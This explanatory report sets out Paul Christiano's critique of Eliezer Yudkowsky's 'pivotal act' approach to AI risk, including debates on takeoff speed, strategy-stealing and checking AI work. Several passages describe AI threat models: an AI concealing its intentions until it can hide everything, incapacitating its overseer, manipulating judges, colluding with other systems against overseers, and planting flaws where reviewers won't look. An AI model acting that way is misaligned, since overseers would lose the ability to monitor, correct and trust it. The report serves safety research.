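# Paul Christiano's critique of the "pivotal act" approach to AI risk

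## What a pivotal act is and why Yudkowsky thought one was needed

A pivotal act is a single action that ends the danger of anyone building a lethal unaligned artificial intelligence (AI). People usually imagine a developer carrying it out with its own AI. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has warned for some twenty years that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after working on AI safety at OpenAI, shares much of that worry but thinks the pivotal act is a misguided answer to it. He explained why on 19 June 2022 in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", partly a response to "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky had posted on 5 June. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do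 any intellectual work a person can.

An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise. Yudkowsky's practical bar for alignment is lower than people often assume. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that. The period of risk is the time during which someone could build an unaligned AI able to disempower humanity. Takeoff is the transition from AI that has a large effect on the world to AI that transforms it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A decisive strategic advantage is enough hard power to impose one's will on every other actor.

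### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky's list has more than forty items, and the case for a pivotal act sits near the top. Put in order, with his item numbers, it goes like this:

1. Several actors will soon be able to build lethal AI (item 4). Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky's figure is that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the strongest developers all held back, the deadline would move, but it would disappear only if progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.
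2. A weak, safe AI in the leader's hands does not help (item 5). Someone else will build the stronger system. A sponge is very safe too, Yudkowsky remarks, and owning one does nothing to stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.
3. While one developer or a handful have AGI, they must therefore use it to stop everyone else, and this takes a very powerful act (item 6).
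4. No AI weak enough to be safe can perform such an act (item 7).
5. So developers must align the first AI that is capable of the act while it is also capable of killing everyone (item 9). They have to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure leaves nobody to learn from it (item 3).

Yudkowsky's argument depends heavily on the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. He supports it first by noting that people have looked for one and found none. He also gives a general reason to expect none, which is that the developers whom the act would stop do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If humans could stop these developers without AI, they could do it today. An AI that makes the difference must therefore be able to do things its operators could not work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks such a system can no longer be assumed safe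 on the grounds that it is weak. His example of a proposal that falls short is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. He grants that this would be "cool", but adds that Facebook's researchers would carry on regardless.

He also thinks developers could not practise a pivotal act. They can repeat a training exercise millions of times when failure is cheap and harmless, but they cannot make a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice (item 11). Any alignment they achieve in safe conditions therefore has to carry over to dangerous conditions that the AI has never encountered.

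Yudkowsky had made an earlier version of the argument on 5 September 2021, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. They discussed a best case in which only a very few actors have AGI for three months to two years, and somebody has to "flip the gameboard" in that time. Ngo asked whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI could save the world merely by proving theorems, he would drop everything else to work on that, although he would still not know how to build such an AI safely. But he saw no route from theorems to safety. His claim that there are no weak pivotal acts is therefore a conjecture about the world, which a single good example would overturn. He states it much more flatly in "AGI Ruin", where he writes that "nothing like that exists".

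If the premises hold, it follows that somebody must use a great deal of power before the rivals catch up, but not that the power must come from one actor in a single act. Most of Yudkowsky's critics have focused on this gap.

### Melting all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example is to "melt all GPUs", or in "AGI Ruin" to burn them. An aligned AI would design nanosystems (molecular-scale machines) that copy themselves, spread through the open air, find and melt the world's GPUs, and do nothing else.

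Yudkowsky does not propose to do this. In his conversation with Ngo, he explains that every act strong enough to qualify lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss in polite company. Naming the act he has in mind would start a quarrel, so he names a different one, and when someone is outraged he can truthfully say that he has no plans to carry it out. He rejects it for a technical reason. Nanosystems loose in the open world would have to handle many complicated details, such as avoiding people, bacteria and vital infrastructure, and an AI that could manage this would need far more alignment work than an AI built for an easier act.

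Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act requires. Anyone with a proposal for aligning AI can ask whether it would work on a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs, and he says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test. Either the system is too weak for the job, or it is strong enough but nobody can say why it would be easy to align.

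Yudkowsky did not consider a temporary setback to AGI development pivotal. When someone suggested dropping a nuclear weapon on every chip factory on Earth, he said this would not qualify, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the surviving chips run AGI. Nanomachines that melted the GPU farms and kept preventing anyone from networking new ones would count, because they would halt AGI development indefinitely.

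Because Yudkowsky describes only a stand-in and keeps his preferred act to himself, nobody can check whether an AI would be easier to align for that act than for the stand-in, or whether the act would be any less alarming to the people it affected.

### What counts as pivotal

Two days before Christiano's post, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed different terms in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but he objects to relying on one person, institution or AI system to bring about the whole change. He uses "pivotal outcome" for the safer state of the world and "pivotal process" for a way of reaching it through many acts by many people and institutions.

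Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One institution imposing this on the world would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territories, they would build the same system through a pivotal process. Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point that nothing powerful enough to do the job alone can be safe because it is weak, and takes this as a reason why no one should try to do it alone.

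Yudkowsky answered in a comment under Critch's post that the immune system sounds gentler than burning GPUs only because Critch left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen his own example "to be frank about these things being scary". It is fair to demand these details, but Critch's distinction still holds, because a frightening system that many governments agree to build differs from one that a single laboratory imposes on them without warning.

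The meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. Yudkowsky's written definition used to cover any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, including an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market did not qualify, and a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies was a borderline case. This broad definition confused practical questions, such as what the easiest pivotal act is, because the answer is very different if destroying the world counts. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's consent, the definition was changed to include only good acts, and "existential catastrophe" became the term for the bad cases.

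Researchers disagree about whether gradual change can count as a pivotal act. Some complained that the term excludes by definition changes such as a steady yearly rise in the share of developers who take safety seriously, and so pushes people towards single dramatic interventions. They pointed to nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe with many layers of defence and hardly ever with one such intervention. Defenders of the term were happy for people to study gradual processes under another name. They wanted to keep "pivotal act" narrow because it forces a planner to say how the period of risk ends, and a collection of vaguely helpful measures may never end it. Christiano's partial measures are an alternative to a pivotal act under the narrow definition but could be part of one under a looser definition, which would leave only a disagreement about who acts and how suddenly.

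### Christiano's post

Christiano lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and then 27 disagreements, which he describes as "mostly stated without argument". Many of the disagreements are about scientific questions, such as how much researchers can learn from experiments before the critical try, how abruptly AI will improve, and whether people can learn to read the inner workings of neural networks. Christiano repeatedly finds a point of Yudkowsky's plausible but his confidence in it unjustified. Two of the disagreements address the pivotal act directly.

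Christiano's fifth disagreement with Yudkowsky is that the notion of a pivotal act "seems misguided". He argues that aligned AI systems can shorten the period of risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI could exploit to grow explosively, meaning unused opportunities to gain power or resources. The risk can therefore fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal. Christiano adds that looking for single decisive acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI laboratories should do.

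In disagreement 6, Christiano says that many of Yudkowsky's examples have a laboratory gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something fairly modest, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same hard power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky appears to consider this route more realistic than ordinary policy influence, even though he believes that building an AI that strong will very probably destroy the world. Christiano argues that this preference requires extreme confidence about the details of how governments behave. Someone who knew much more about government than Christiano does might be justified in that confidence, but he sees no sign that Yudkowsky is. He concedes that a policy success on this scale would be historically unusual, but still thinks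 its probability is higher than the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity. He also thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be for an AI developer, how forcefully governments would respond to the prospect, and "how toxic this kind of plan is".

None of this comes from someone who expects things to go smoothly. Among the agreements, Christiano grants that:

- an AI catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity for resistance;
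- there may be no "fire alarm", that is, no broad consensus about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year;
- even with a consensus, the world might respond in a totally unproductive way;
- takeoff is more likely to last years than decades, with a real chance that it lasts months;
- a policy of not building powerful AI would require international coordination of a kind that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to defect was smaller.

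In 2019, Christiano had put the odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge of this size at 50-50, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence further. In a comment under the post, he guessed there was a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. So he and Yudkowsky mostly agree about how dangerous and urgent the problem is. They disagree about whether a pivotal act is the only thing that could work, and about who could be trusted to carry it out.

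### Yudkowsky's response

In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader described a private list of objections to "AGI Ruin" that largely matched Christiano's. One objection was that a pivotal act by an aligned AI might not be the only way to prevent unaligned ones. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, wondered whether people were afraid to voice disagreement until Christiano had done so, and urged anyone who believed they had solutions to speak up. He did not address the objection about pivotal acts.

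Yudkowsky also responded to Christiano's claim that an ARC report described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in "AGI Ruin". He skimmed the report, could not find them collected anywhere, and said that researchers should gather such lists in one place. Christiano referred him to a footnote with ten examples. They also disagreed about training AI to imitate human thought. Yudkowsky said that developers can make powerful AI this way, and that the training, taken to its limit, produces a powerful "mesa-optimizer", a system that has learned to pursue its own goals and imitates people as a means to them. Christiano replied that the important question is whether this happens before or after the AI becomes superhuman, and that Yudkowsky had given little argument about the timing.

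Yudkowsky wrote nothing there about disagreements 5 and 6. His position on them has to be drawn from his 2021 conversation with Ngo, "AGI Ruin" and remarks such as his comment to Critch. The conversation and "AGI Ruin" both predate Christiano's post, so they contain the view Christiano was attacking and can't be a rebuttal of his objections.

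## Whether many partial measures can replace one decisive act

In Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act, aligned AI speeds up alignment research, demonstrates the danger and uses up free energy. He covers all three in a single sentence of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, so most of the detail comes from his other remarks and his arguments with readers in the comments.

### What aligned AI could do

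AI that helps with alignment research can make safe methods work better and reduce the time, money and performance that developers lose by using them. Developers who worry less about the danger will use a safe method only if these losses are small. If the losses are close to zero, even developers who have never thought about the danger may adopt it, in which case nobody has to stop them by force. Christiano's argument also does not depend on knowing in advance which method will work. He calls hopes for alignment "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several approaches might be enough. He adds that people will certainly be trying to solve the problem, whereas AI systems that try to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed at significant parts of it. Yudkowsky doubts that AI can contribute much to this research before it becomes dangerous.

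In December 2022 Christiano guessed that developers would put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, expected 1% to 5%. He worried more that the money would achieve little, because funders find it very hard to tell good alignment work from bad.

Demonstrating the risk is supposed to buy time. Christiano said in the same discussion that people objected to slowing down because existing AI systems posed an extremely small risk, and that they were right about those systems. To change their minds, researchers would need evidence much closer to the feared event. He described an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats, while researchers make the AI steadily more capable. If the AI behaved well until it could incapacitate the overseer, and then did so without any earlier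 failed attempts, anyone who saw this would have a concrete reason not to trust good behaviour in a more powerful system.

Christiano thought evidence of this kind would slow the leading companies, though not for long. He expected a delay of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. People might accept the demonstration and still be unable to fix the problem or measure it precisely, in which case development would pause briefly and then resume. The value of any delay would therefore depend on what researchers did with the time. Alfour doubted that a demonstration would achieve even this much, because he thought bad behaviour in a laboratory would not persuade people and a capable AI would not misbehave outside the laboratory until it expected to win.

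"Free energy" refers to unused opportunities that an AI could exploit to grow explosively, such as badly secured computers, profitable trades that nobody has made, or inventions that nobody has developed. If aligned AI systems have already secured the computers, made the trades and developed the inventions, an unaligned AI of similar ability would have little left to exploit. Christiano argues similarly in his second disagreement with Yudkowsky. He says that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research and development. The dangerous AI would then face a world with much better technology than today's.

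### How small reductions add up

Whether partial measures are enough depends on how large the hazard is at the start and how quickly it falls. The hazard is the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. The numbers below are an illustration invented for this report.

With a constant hazard of 10%, the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. That is 35% after ten years and about half a percent after fifty, and it tends to zero. Now suppose that research, demonstrations and better defences together cut the hazard by 15% of its value each year, so that it goes from 10% to 8.5%, then to about 7.2%, and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is the product

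(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.85) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.85²) × …

which comes to about 50%. No single year's improvement is decisive. If people waste the first year and the hazard stays at 10% for a second one, long-run survival drops from 50% to 45%.

| Hazard in the first year | Fall in the hazard each year | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 71% |
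| 30% | 15% | 11% |
| 90% | 15% | about 0.01% |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky's view. If the first dangerous systems will almost certainly kill everyone, a steady improvement of 15% a year comes far too late, and only something that removes most of the hazard at once will help. Someone who puts the starting hazard at 10% can reasonably work on making it fall faster. A large part of the dispute about pivotal acts is therefore about how dangerous the first few years will be.

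One complaint is that a collection of helpful measures may never end the period of risk. Even if the risk falls every year, long-run survival is not guaranteed. If the risk were 10% in the first year, then a half, a third and a quarter of that in the next three years, and so on, the yearly risks would add up without limit. The chance of survival would therefore tend to zero, but so slowly that it would still be 59% after a century. Partial measures that never end the danger could thus still give people a long time to find something that does.

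Christiano asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, whether shorter timelines should change any of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that most would survive, but that a 50% chance of a singularity by 2030, instead of Christiano's 15%, would mean a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress in understanding how AI systems work and fewer useful warnings. He took Christiano's typical future to be one in which humans are still in charge in 2035, minor disasters have taught policymakers to take the risk seriously, there are probably treaties, and the field has ten times as many brilliant and experienced alignment researchers. Kokotajlo thought humanity would have better than even odds in that world, but he did not expect it to happen. In the terms of the table, he thought the hazard would start higher and there would be fewer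 years in which to reduce it.

Eli Tyre, in an exchange with Christiano under the post in 2022 and 2023, compared the idea to "escape velocity" in life extension. If medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives every year, nobody has to cure ageing in one step. Likewise, each year of work with aligned AI might put off catastrophe by more than a year. But Tyre objected that small differences in growth rate compound. A system that grows slightly faster than the others eventually far surpasses them, and any protection good enough to prevent that itself seems pivotal. Christiano answered that a modest delay, together with alignment that takes fewer resources, can gain more than a year per year.

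Compounding is a real problem, but its urgency depends on the growth rates. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with a thousandth of everyone else's resources and doubles them each year, while everyone else's grow by half. It needs 24 years to catch up. If it grows by 55% a year against their 50%, it needs about two centuries. Christiano's reply is convincing even in the 24-year case, because developers could replace their safety methods many times over in that time. If the same growth happened every month, the AI that doubles its resources would catch up in two years, and a delay of six months would matter much less.

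Another commenter, ESRogs, answered Tyre's objection by arguing that growth depends on trade. A company that grows quickly has to buy from and sell to other people, who share in the gains. If it cut itself off, it would lose most of what made it grow. This is a good reason to expect an AI working within the ordinary economy to enrich others as it grows, but a weaker one once the AI can build its own chips, power stations and robots, or take what it wants without paying.

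### Whether anyone would use up the free energy

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects dangerous AI to arrive with very little warning, questioned whether aligned AI would use up the free energy. He described three cases in which it would not, despite being as capable as the unaligned AI.

- People may not trust the aligned AI enough. Its developers may have succeeded without being able to prove it, and so refuse to give it money, machines or freedom to act. An unaligned AI that has escaped does not need their permission.
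- Law and social norms may forbid the necessary step. An aligned AI that respects the law will not break into a stranger's computer, even to repair it, but an unaligned AI can break in and take the machine over.
- Attack may be easier than defence. Releasing a virus takes far less work than protecting everyone from it, and a defender who knows exactly how to make the virus is not much safer for knowing.

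Another commenter called this the likely crux of the disagreement, and that seems right. If aligned AI uses up the free energy, an unaligned AI that appears later is a serious nuisance that the police, security companies and other AI systems can contain. Otherwise, having many aligned AI systems does not make the unaligned one much less dangerous, and somebody has to stop people from building it at all, which is the purpose of a pivotal act.

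Christiano had worked on the underlying question nearly three years earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, published on 16 September 2019. In some symmetrical board games, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win. Christiano applied this argument to AI. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they turned out to want. If this holds, and aligned AI systems start with most of the world's resources, their owners should keep most of the influence without disarming anyone.

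Byrnes's cases are ways the assumption can fail. Where trust or law is the obstacle, people decline to use a good strategy that is available to them. They can copy the strategy where attack is easier than defence, but this does not help, because attacking in return does not undo the attack they have suffered.

The case against pivotal acts depends on a condition that Christiano discussed with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, under the 2019 post. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano was really proposing a goal, which was to make the assumption true. Pursuing that goal makes sense only if success would give people most of what they want and is not too hard to achieve. Otherwise, Wei Dai wrote, it would be better to seek an advantage big enough to "take over the world" and prevent unaligned AI, or to try to coordinate the world's governments. Christiano replied that he had meant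 the phrase as a premise to use in other arguments, and agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

Wei Dai also argued that an AI cannot easily be both obedient and competitive, because humans make mistakes about how to reach their own goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself, especially when unaligned systems can exploit human errors. Christiano answered that the AI would not be limited to narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Its user could ask it to acquire influence and make sure the user stayed in control of it. Wei Dai suspected him of using "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense when arguing that the AI was safe and in a broad sense when arguing that it could compete. Christiano explained that he meant what the user would want on reflection, which can include gathering resources whose use the user does not yet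 understand. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it requires the AI to judge correctly what its user would want on reflection, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

Christiano added another possible failure to the list. Even after researchers understand alignment, some people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. A smaller share of the world's resources would then serve human purposes, even without an attack.

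Computer security provides the best evidence so far on the balance of attack and defence. Attackers often exploit flaws that already have a fix. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

A working defence against WannaCry existed, so the attack is not evidence that computers are impossible to defend. It is less encouraging about free energy. An unpatched computer is a clear example of free energy, and WannaCry spread because many owners had not applied a remedy that was known, legal and cheap. That is closer to Byrnes's worry about whether people will let defences be used than to his worry that attack is inherently easier. Better AI could help if owners let it install patches for them. But people wrote WannaCry, so the case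 is a poor guide to an AI that could invent new kinds of attack. It is no guide to biology, where defences can't be sent to everyone as a software update.

### Whether survival needs a plan

Yudkowsky would object that all this is still not a plan. In "AGI Ruin" he wrote that surviving worlds have had a written, public plan for decades, while in ours he can immediately see gaping holes in every candidate. Christiano's disagreement 26 is that surviving worlds do not have a plan "in the sense Eliezer is looking for". He adds that Yudkowsky does not seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real world, and says he sees no reason to defer to him on this.

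Kokotajlo presumed Christiano thought there was a plan that merely fell short of Yudkowsky's standards, and asked him what it was. Richard Ngo replied that the disagreement was less about holes in a plan than about how much detail something needs before it counts as one. He argued that "Keep doing alignment research until the problem is solved" is a plan of sorts, and that whether it has a hole depends on how hard alignment is, which people were already arguing about. The Wright brothers succeeded in flying, but Ngo did not think they had a plan that Yudkowsky would have accepted.

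Christiano similarly thinks that most worlds, whether or not they survive, lack the kind of plan Yudkowsky describes. He thinks the best worlds would have many good plans and extensive analysis of how each might play out, though even there the plans might not matter most in people's decisions. But he is not content with the current lack of a plan. In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, he describes the current approach as roughly to learn about the problem if it turns out to be real and to improve the methods step by step. He says that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, it would be better to have something ready that at least looks workable on paper.

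Ngo's example is a good one for engineering in general, but the Wright brothers could crash a glider, repair it and try again. Alignment researchers can work this way only if their early failures are survivable and teach them something about the later, dangerous systems.

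## Whether AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous

Partial measures can take the place of a pivotal act only if AI becomes useful to alignment researchers before it can overpower people. Christiano expects this to happen. Yudkowsky thinks an AI good enough to make a real difference to alignment would already be dangerous. Christiano's hope also requires people to be able to tell which of an AI's research ideas are sound, because otherwise the ideas won't help them.

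### Speeding up both kinds of research

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that AI will improve AI as people do, through ordinary research and development (disagreement 4). He expects AI systems to get better at this gradually, with no crucial threshold at which a system becomes smart enough to improve itself. They will contribute in small ways, by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research (disagreement 7). By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly as well.

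Christiano grants that if people cannot solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI would. He claims only that self-improvement does not by itself rush the world into lethal danger, because it speeds up alignment work too.

Much depends on the two speed-ups being similar. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace AI would become dangerous in ten years and researchers would solve alignment in eight. If AI makes both kinds of work ten times faster, AI becomes dangerous after twelve months and researchers solve alignment in just under ten, so the order stays the same. If alignment work becomes only five times faster, the solution takes about nineteen months and comes too late. Alignment work may speed up less because developers can score much of AI research automatically, by a model's speed or error rate, but nobody has an equally good score for alignment. Even an equal speed-up leaves less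 time for anything that moves at a human pace, such as legislation.

Christiano originally went further and wrote that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it understood most of the world better than people do. A reader called this a high bar, and Christiano withdrew the claim. He still thought AI's contribution could be large compared with humans', but he expected people to have plenty to add because their strengths would differ from AI's.

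### "Nonwet water"

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a safe AI researcher in November 2021, seven months before Christiano's post, in the last of a series of conversations that MIRI later published. Richard Ngo had suggested that AI systems might do alignment research better than people while remaining too narrow to destroy the world. Discussing this suggestion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Yudkowsky compared a safely weak system that does a world-saving task to "nonwet water", and called alignment research an extreme case. In his view, the danger comes from the power of the work itself, however the system does it. Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had earlier listed the same idea among the more plausible miracles.

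Yudkowsky suspected that the idea sounds hopeful only because people leave it vague. He distinguished three things that "AI helping with alignment" might mean:

- A very smart AI hands over the equivalent of a textbook from the future, which explains how to build a robust superintelligence. This would be enough, but an AI that can do it can also kill everyone.
- AI helps with chores such as literature reviews. This is safe and changes little. If literature reviews could save the world, Yudkowsky said, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them.
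- Researchers use AI to translate the inner workings of neural networks into human language. Yudkowsky had many ideas of this kind himself and guessed that about 5% of them would work. He expected the result to be better evidence that the systems were planning to kill people, with no way to make them stop.

Shah said he meant the last of these. He thought an AI could become very good at connecting a network's activity to human concepts without becoming a general planner, and that researchers could use its findings to change the network, for instance by training the network on cases that bring out bad behaviour. He also argued that many imperfect safeguards raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal. For example, if an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that those people do not see where it leads. Shah thought there was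 a real chance that such safeguards would hold until AI could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answered that having people carry out a plan powerful enough to save the world makes it hardly any safer.

The request for concrete detail is a fair response to vague talk of AI "helping". The remark about literature reviews is weaker than it sounds, because work that isn't worth buying at human wages may be well worth buying at a thousandth of the price. Christiano's argument relies on a great deal of such work adding up. Whether it adds up to a solution depends on how hard alignment is, which Shah thought was the real disagreement.

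### Gradual progress and the order of events

Christiano's confidence that useful AI comes first rests partly on his view of takeoff. He set out that view in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and Yudkowsky's running comments on the essay began the exchange between them (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one and would already have transformed the world almost as much.

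Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have almost as much impact. He compared this AI to the first nuclear reactor an hour before it went critical, when it was nearly critical but produced no useful power. He also estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He expected economic growth to continue at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

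In another of his examples, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing waits, because it does not want its operators to catch it, and strikes once it is certain it can hide everything. The difference in ability may be tiny, and the operators would see no intermediate behavior.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting for the general usefulness that AI developers aim for, so human technology should advance more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can produce a huge range of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a change like that. Christiano later addressed concealment, arguing that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back (disagreement 3). An AI able to build nanotechnology would therefore come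 after others that had openly done something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument against an AI that hides its skills from the start, but it helps less against one that shows all its skills and conceals only what it means to do with them.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find evidence that would separate their views. Yudkowsky suggested EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. By one estimate, a version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, would have needed roughly four times as many. This didn't surprise Christiano much, because he thought methods had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, and few people were working on the problem. He said it would seriously challenge his view if a clever insight in a field where few people worked led to a big application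 of AI. He predicted that any line of research leading to transformative AI would have more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021.

This prediction has done well so far. Some of the world's most heavily funded companies built the most capable systems of late 2026 by scaling up language models and training them further. Yudkowsky can still say that the decisive jump lies ahead, but that makes it hard to know what would count as evidence against him before then.

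Gradual progress would not prove Christiano right that AI will become useful for safety before it becomes dangerous, however. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay partly about "AGI Ruin", describes a habit of dividing AI systems into weak ones, which will not kill anyone but cannot help much, and strong ones, separated from them by a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves smoothly, there will be systems in between. But these may become able to kill people before they become able to save them, and this can happen as easily with smooth progress as with jagged progress.

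If AI becomes useful for safety before it becomes dangerous, the speed of takeoff determines how long the period in between lasts. Suppose AI has to double in ability four times between becoming a serious help to alignment researchers and becoming able to overpower people. The researchers would have four years if it doubles every year and four months if it doubles every month. If AI becomes dangerous first, slower progress means they wait longer for its help while the danger is already there.

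Even Christiano does not expect the period to be long. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. When a reader pointed out that AI could improve much faster than human brains, he agreed, and guessed further improvements would take months or years, most likely years. Steven Byrnes was more pessimistic. He expected the danger to come from a more brain-like kind of AI than language models, and thought it might be able to destroy the world a couple of years after it attracted most of the field's attention, or even as soon as it did.

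### Checking an AI's work

A useful AI researcher would soon produce more ideas than people could try. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky argues that people could not safely judge the ones that mattered, because the AI would exploit facts its operators did not know and the world is too complicated for them to trace the consequences of its output (items 29 and 30). If they could work out all the effects of its plan in advance, he says, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that area. His example in the conversation with Shah was a design for nanomachinery, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check.

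Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident (disagreement 19). He says that verifying a result is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. His examples include papers, computer chips and physical theories. Judging a good paper takes less skill than writing one, and engineers can test a chip they could not have designed. Many physicists who could never have come up with general relativity can check its predictions against measurements.

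John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that knowing what to ask is itself the expertise. Someone who tests a chip has to know which faults to look for, and a buyer without that knowledge may accept a product that an expert would reject. This is a serious problem for alignment, where researchers still disagree about which tests matter. But checking may still be easier than producing, since a field can build up a list of good questions over many projects and reuse it.

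The objection that an AI might design its proposals to deceive is harder to answer. Christiano's examples mostly involve honest mistakes, such as errors in a physical theory, which nobody has tried to hide. An AI trying to get a flawed proposal approved will put the flaw where reviewers are least likely to look. How easily reviewers can check an average paper is therefore weak evidence about the worst case, which matters most if a single bad proposal can be fatal.

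Christiano's remedy is to have AI systems look for faults in one another's proposals. Yudkowsky expects this to fail because an AI capable of a pivotal act would also be very good at manipulating the people judging the debate, and because sufficiently advanced systems would cooperate with each other against their overseers. Christiano thinks an AI with a roughly human mix of abilities would become superhuman at research and persuasion at about the same time, and that either could come first (disagreement 25). Developers can make research ability more likely to come first by training AI mainly for research, giving it research tools and having many systems work together. He also weakly suspects that AI has more of a natural advantage in research, since human evolution did little to prepare people for it. He says developers need not rely on the systems' own incentives to prevent cooperation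 between them, because they can keep training until they find a system that raises compelling objections (disagreement 24). Developers still have to recognise a compelling objection, so some of the original problem remains.

### What Christiano expected

Christiano guessed in 2022 that there was only a 40% chance of a singularity by 2040. If that is right, there would probably be many years in which to use helpful AI. The same year, he put the probability of an irreversible loss of control at 10 to 20%. In April 2023, in *My views on "doom"*, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

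Someone could accept these figures and still think that useful AI will probably come first. Kokotajlo warns that shorter timelines weaken hopes for coordination, and his warning also applies to research help from AI that arrives only shortly before AI becomes dangerous.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has begun to improve AI in much the way Christiano described. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to computer programs and keeps the ones that score best on automatic tests. AlphaEvolve made one important computation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%. This self-improvement looks like ordinary engineering, which supports disagreement 4. But AlphaEvolve worked because a computer could score every attempt, so its success is weak evidence about problems where attempts can't be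 scored that way.

Measuring the overall effect on researchers is harder. METR's "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (July 2025) reported an experiment with 16 programmers that randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason not to rely on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. A speed-up in programming also does not show how much faster alignment research becomes, which is what disagreement 7 depends on.

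AI systems are developing dangerous abilities alongside useful ones, before the useful ones have matured. During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real companies, though that is far short of overpowering humanity.

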